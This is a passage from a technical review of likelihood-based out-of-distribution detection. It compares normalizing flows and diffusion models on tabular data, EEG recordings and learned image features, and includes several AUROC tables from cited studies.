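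It can also make a dataset look hard when the detectors share an inversion, ranking anomalies as more normal than the normal data. Several of the competitors measure something close to density, so anomalies in the dense middle of the normal data would invert their rankings. This may have happened on yeast, where a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, had an AUROC of 0.354. Reversing its ranking would give 0.646, higher than any detector in the comparison scored without reversal. The typicality test also improved the result on yeast by about 8%, although it lowered the mean over all 47 tables from 0.858 to 0.818.

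Only one of the 47 AUROCs is below 0.5, which shows that inversions are rare in these tables. This count is better evidence than the definition.

### Dimension and correlation

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images to the small number of columns, fewer than 100 in most ADBench tables, and to weaker correlation between columns than between pixels. The number of columns cannot be the whole explanation, because the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.875 on InternetAds, the widest table. InternetAds has 1,555 columns, about half the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

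The researchers measure correlation across a whole dataset by dividing its intrinsic dimension by its ambient dimension (the number of values per item). If every value varied independently, the ratio would be 1. They estimate the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. On artificial Gaussian data, the estimate fell as they strengthened the correlations, as it should.

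| Data | Ambient dimension | Intrinsic dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pixels | 784 | 15 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 pixels | 3,072 | 11 | 0.004 |
| SVHN pixels | 3,072 | 7 | 0.002 |
| Magic gamma (table) | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Satellite (table) | 36 | 15 | 0.42 |
| Waveform (table) | 21 | 17 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a pretrained network | 512 | 23 | 0.045 |
| SVHN, features from a pretrained network | 512 | 18 | 0.035 |

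Images and tables have about the same intrinsic dimension, but their ratios differ by a factor of 20 or more, almost entirely because images have a higher ambient dimension. The ratio also depends on how intrinsic dimension is estimated. An estimator based on principal components gives waveform an intrinsic dimension of 2, which would lower its ratio to about 0.1.

Kim and colleagues report that 82% of the tables on which the flow did not rank in the top two have a ratio below 0.5. They don't give the same figure for the other 19 tables, so a low ratio may be just as common where the flow does well. The ratio also gives the wrong prediction for images. It depends only on the training data, and SVHN has a lower ratio than CIFAR-10, so the model trained on SVHN should be the one that fails, but it is the one that works.

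The kind of anomaly may matter more. Kim and colleagues generated four kinds of artificial anomaly from the Satellite table, and the likelihood detected all of them with an AUROC of at least 0.99. They made the first by multiplying the covariance of the normal data by five, the second by drawing values uniformly from a slightly enlarged range, and the third by removing the dependence between columns. All three changes should raise the entropy. They made the fourth by moving the data's clusters away from the origin, which should not lower it. By the entropy identity, an exact density can give unfamiliar data a higher average log-likelihood than normal data only if the unfamiliar data have lower entropy, so none of these anomalies could really test for inversion.

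Real anomalies in tables may also often be more varied than normal cases, since frauds and faults can differ from those cases in many ways. House numbers, by contrast, vary less than photographs. Nobody has measured the entropies of the ADBench anomalies, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the type of anomaly may contribute to their result.

### Recordings of brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A two-second recording from 19 electrodes at 100 samples per second contains 3,800 values, somewhat more than a CIFAR-10 image. The values are also strongly correlated, because neighbouring samples and neighbouring electrodes pick up similar signals.

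Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained continuous normalizing flows on EEG recordings from two hospital collections, TUAB and CAUEEG. They made OOD data by altering the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic. A low-pass filter removes fast activity, and a high-pass filter removes slow activity. Resampling a recording to a higher rate has the effect of slowing it down, because the model treats its input as 100 samples per second. Shuffling assigns electrodes to the wrong channels, and re-referencing changes the reference point for the voltages.

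The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood. The second column gives the rough share of the original frequency range that each change leaves empty, calculated from the filter settings and sampling rates.

| Change to the recording | Frequencies left empty | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter at 2 Hz | 2% | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| High-pass filter at 8 Hz | 14% | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Resampling to 125 Hz | 20% | 0.369 | 0.286 |
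| Low-pass filter at 30 Hz | 41% | 0.246 | 0.186 |
| Resampling to 200 Hz | 50% | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Low-pass filter at 15 Hz | 71% | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| All channels shuffled | none | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| Re-referencing to the electrode at the top of the head | none | 0.950 | 0.992 |

The inversion is therefore not limited to images. The 15 Hz filter, at 0.007, produces a stronger inversion than Glow showed on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

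The entropy explanation fits this pattern well. Under an exact Gaussian density, erasing all variation in one direction raises the data's average log-likelihood by half a nat, however little the data varied there. If EEG were Gaussian, the 15 Hz filter would erase about 71% of the 3,800 directions and raise the average log-likelihood under the exact density by roughly 1,300 nats. Real EEG is not Gaussian, but the measured AUROCs do fall almost in step as the share of frequencies left empty rises.

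Shuffling reorders the values, so a fixed shuffle leaves the entropy unchanged, and an exact density cannot give the shuffled data a higher average log-likelihood than the original data. Re-referencing is even easier to detect, because the researchers prepared the training data so that the 19 channels sum to zero at every instant, and channels recorded with a different reference do not.

Bomatter and Gouk also varied the amount of training data, starting from 125 segments. On recordings resampled to 200 Hz, the likelihood became a worse detector as the training set grew. The exact-density reading predicts this, since a better estimate should come closer to a density that has the inversion. The result fits the estimation reading only if even the largest training set was far too small.

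The failure would matter in practice. The accuracy of a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal fell from 80.5% on unaltered recordings to 67.5% when the researchers mixed in an equal number of resampled ones. A likelihood threshold would let most of the resampled recordings through. SITN, the test on latent codes that Bomatter and Gouk had introduced with a colleague, detected the resampled recordings with an AUROC of 0.989 and those with the 15 Hz filter with an AUROC of 0.990.

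### Likelihoods of learned features

Several groups have fitted a density model to the features that a pretrained encoder computes from familiar images, and scored new images by the likelihood of their features. This score is not a likelihood of the image itself. An encoder discards information, so two very different images can have the same features, and the encoder is not a change of coordinates like those of Le Lan and Dinh.

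Training on learned features instead of pixels corrects the likelihood ranking of the original pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on features from ResNet-18, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The pixel model gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, while the feature model gave it lower ones. They conclude that likelihood is "not inherently flawed" and that the problem is in the image space.

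Järve and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a diffusion model that also used ResNet-18 features. Its likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.933 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where Glow's likelihood is hardly better than guessing. They compared it with six of the best methods from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, all using the same encoder. Each result below is an average over several OOD datasets.

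| Training data | Likelihood, similar OOD data | Six other methods | Likelihood, distant OOD data | Six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.75 to 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.52 | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.88 to 0.94 |

The method fails on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes. A single Gaussian that ignores correlations outperformed the diffusion model there, scoring 0.71 on similar data and 0.77 on distant data, although it did much worse than the diffusion model on CIFAR-10. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. If so, the failure is an estimation error, and it occurred in a space of only 512 dimensions.

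Ding and colleagues had more success at a larger scale. They used all 1,000 classes of ImageNet as familiar data, four other collections as OOD data, and nine different encoders. The table shows four encoders that all produce 768 features and have nearly the same architecture. The last column gives the average for a simple method they compared against, which uses the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images.

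| Encoder | Training | Likelihood, iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Likelihood, average of four collections | Nearest neighbours, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labelled images | 0.991 | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 0.993 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | Unlabelled images | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| MAE | Unlabelled images | 0.414 | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Adding the classifier's predicted classes to the ViT version raised its average to 0.964, just above the best established method's 0.962. But with three convolutional encoders, the likelihood averaged between 0.82 and 0.83, and nearest neighbours did better with each.

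Among diffusion models fitted to DINOv2 features, those with better likelihoods on held-out images also detected out-of-distribution data better. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with a mixture of Gaussians on ImageNet features, so a better fit does not always improve detection, even with learned features.

Kim and colleagues also tested NICE on features from ten datasets of images and text. It beat the competing neural detectors on nine of them. Its AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 but 0.584 on SVHN, with the normal and anomalous images in each test drawn from the same dataset. On the five text datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.759 for news articles down to 0.501 for film reviews. The other detectors also did poorly on film reviews, with AUROCs between 0.467 and 0.540. These results show no clear inversion on text features, but the experiments did not include models that assign a likelihood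 to the text itself.

### What the encoder contributes

Learned features have fewer dimensions than pixels, may be less correlated, and reflect what the encoder learned during its own training. If likelihoods detect out-of-distribution data when computed on features, we can't tell from that result alone which of these differences mattered, although some comparisons hold one or two of them roughly constant.

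When Kim and colleagues reduced images to 512 independent components, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.29. With 512 principal components, which are uncorrelated but not independent, it was 0.095. ResNet-18 features also have 512 dimensions, and their likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.933. Fewer dimensions and weaker correlations were not enough to detect SVHN reliably without a trained encoder. The comparison is imperfect because the first two figures come from a RealNVP flow and the third from a diffusion model.

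MAE and DINO offer a cleaner comparison, because both encoders have the same architecture, produce 768 features and learned from the same unlabelled ImageNet photographs. Ding and colleagues also fitted the same kind of diffusion model to each. MAE learned by filling in hidden patches of an image, which favours features that capture local appearance, while DINO learned to give similar features to different views of the same image. On iNaturalist, the likelihood is a fairly good detector with DINO's features but is inverted with MAE's. Nearest neighbours also fell below 0.5 with MAE, at 0.480, so the features seem to be the problem. Nobody reported the intrinsic dimensions of the two sets of features, so correlation could still play a part.

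The encoder's training also has to suit the task. Ding and colleagues fitted their model to microscope images of tumour-free tissue and tested whether it flagged images with tumours. The likelihood's AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

The encoder therefore supplies information about which differences count, much as chosen outliers do. The ViT encoder had learned from labelled images in ImageNet-21K, which covers far more categories than the 1,000 treated as familiar, so it may already have learned to recognise some of the supposedly unfamiliar ones.

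Learned features can also lose the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Bomatter and Gouk took features from their EEG classifier and measured each recording's distance from the centre of the nearest class, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian to each class. After the 8 Hz high-pass filter, this score had an AUROC of 0.285 on TUAB and 0.153 on CAUEEG, a stronger inversion than with the likelihood of the raw recordings. The classifier had 64 filters in each layer, so the inversion probably occurred in only 64 dimensions.
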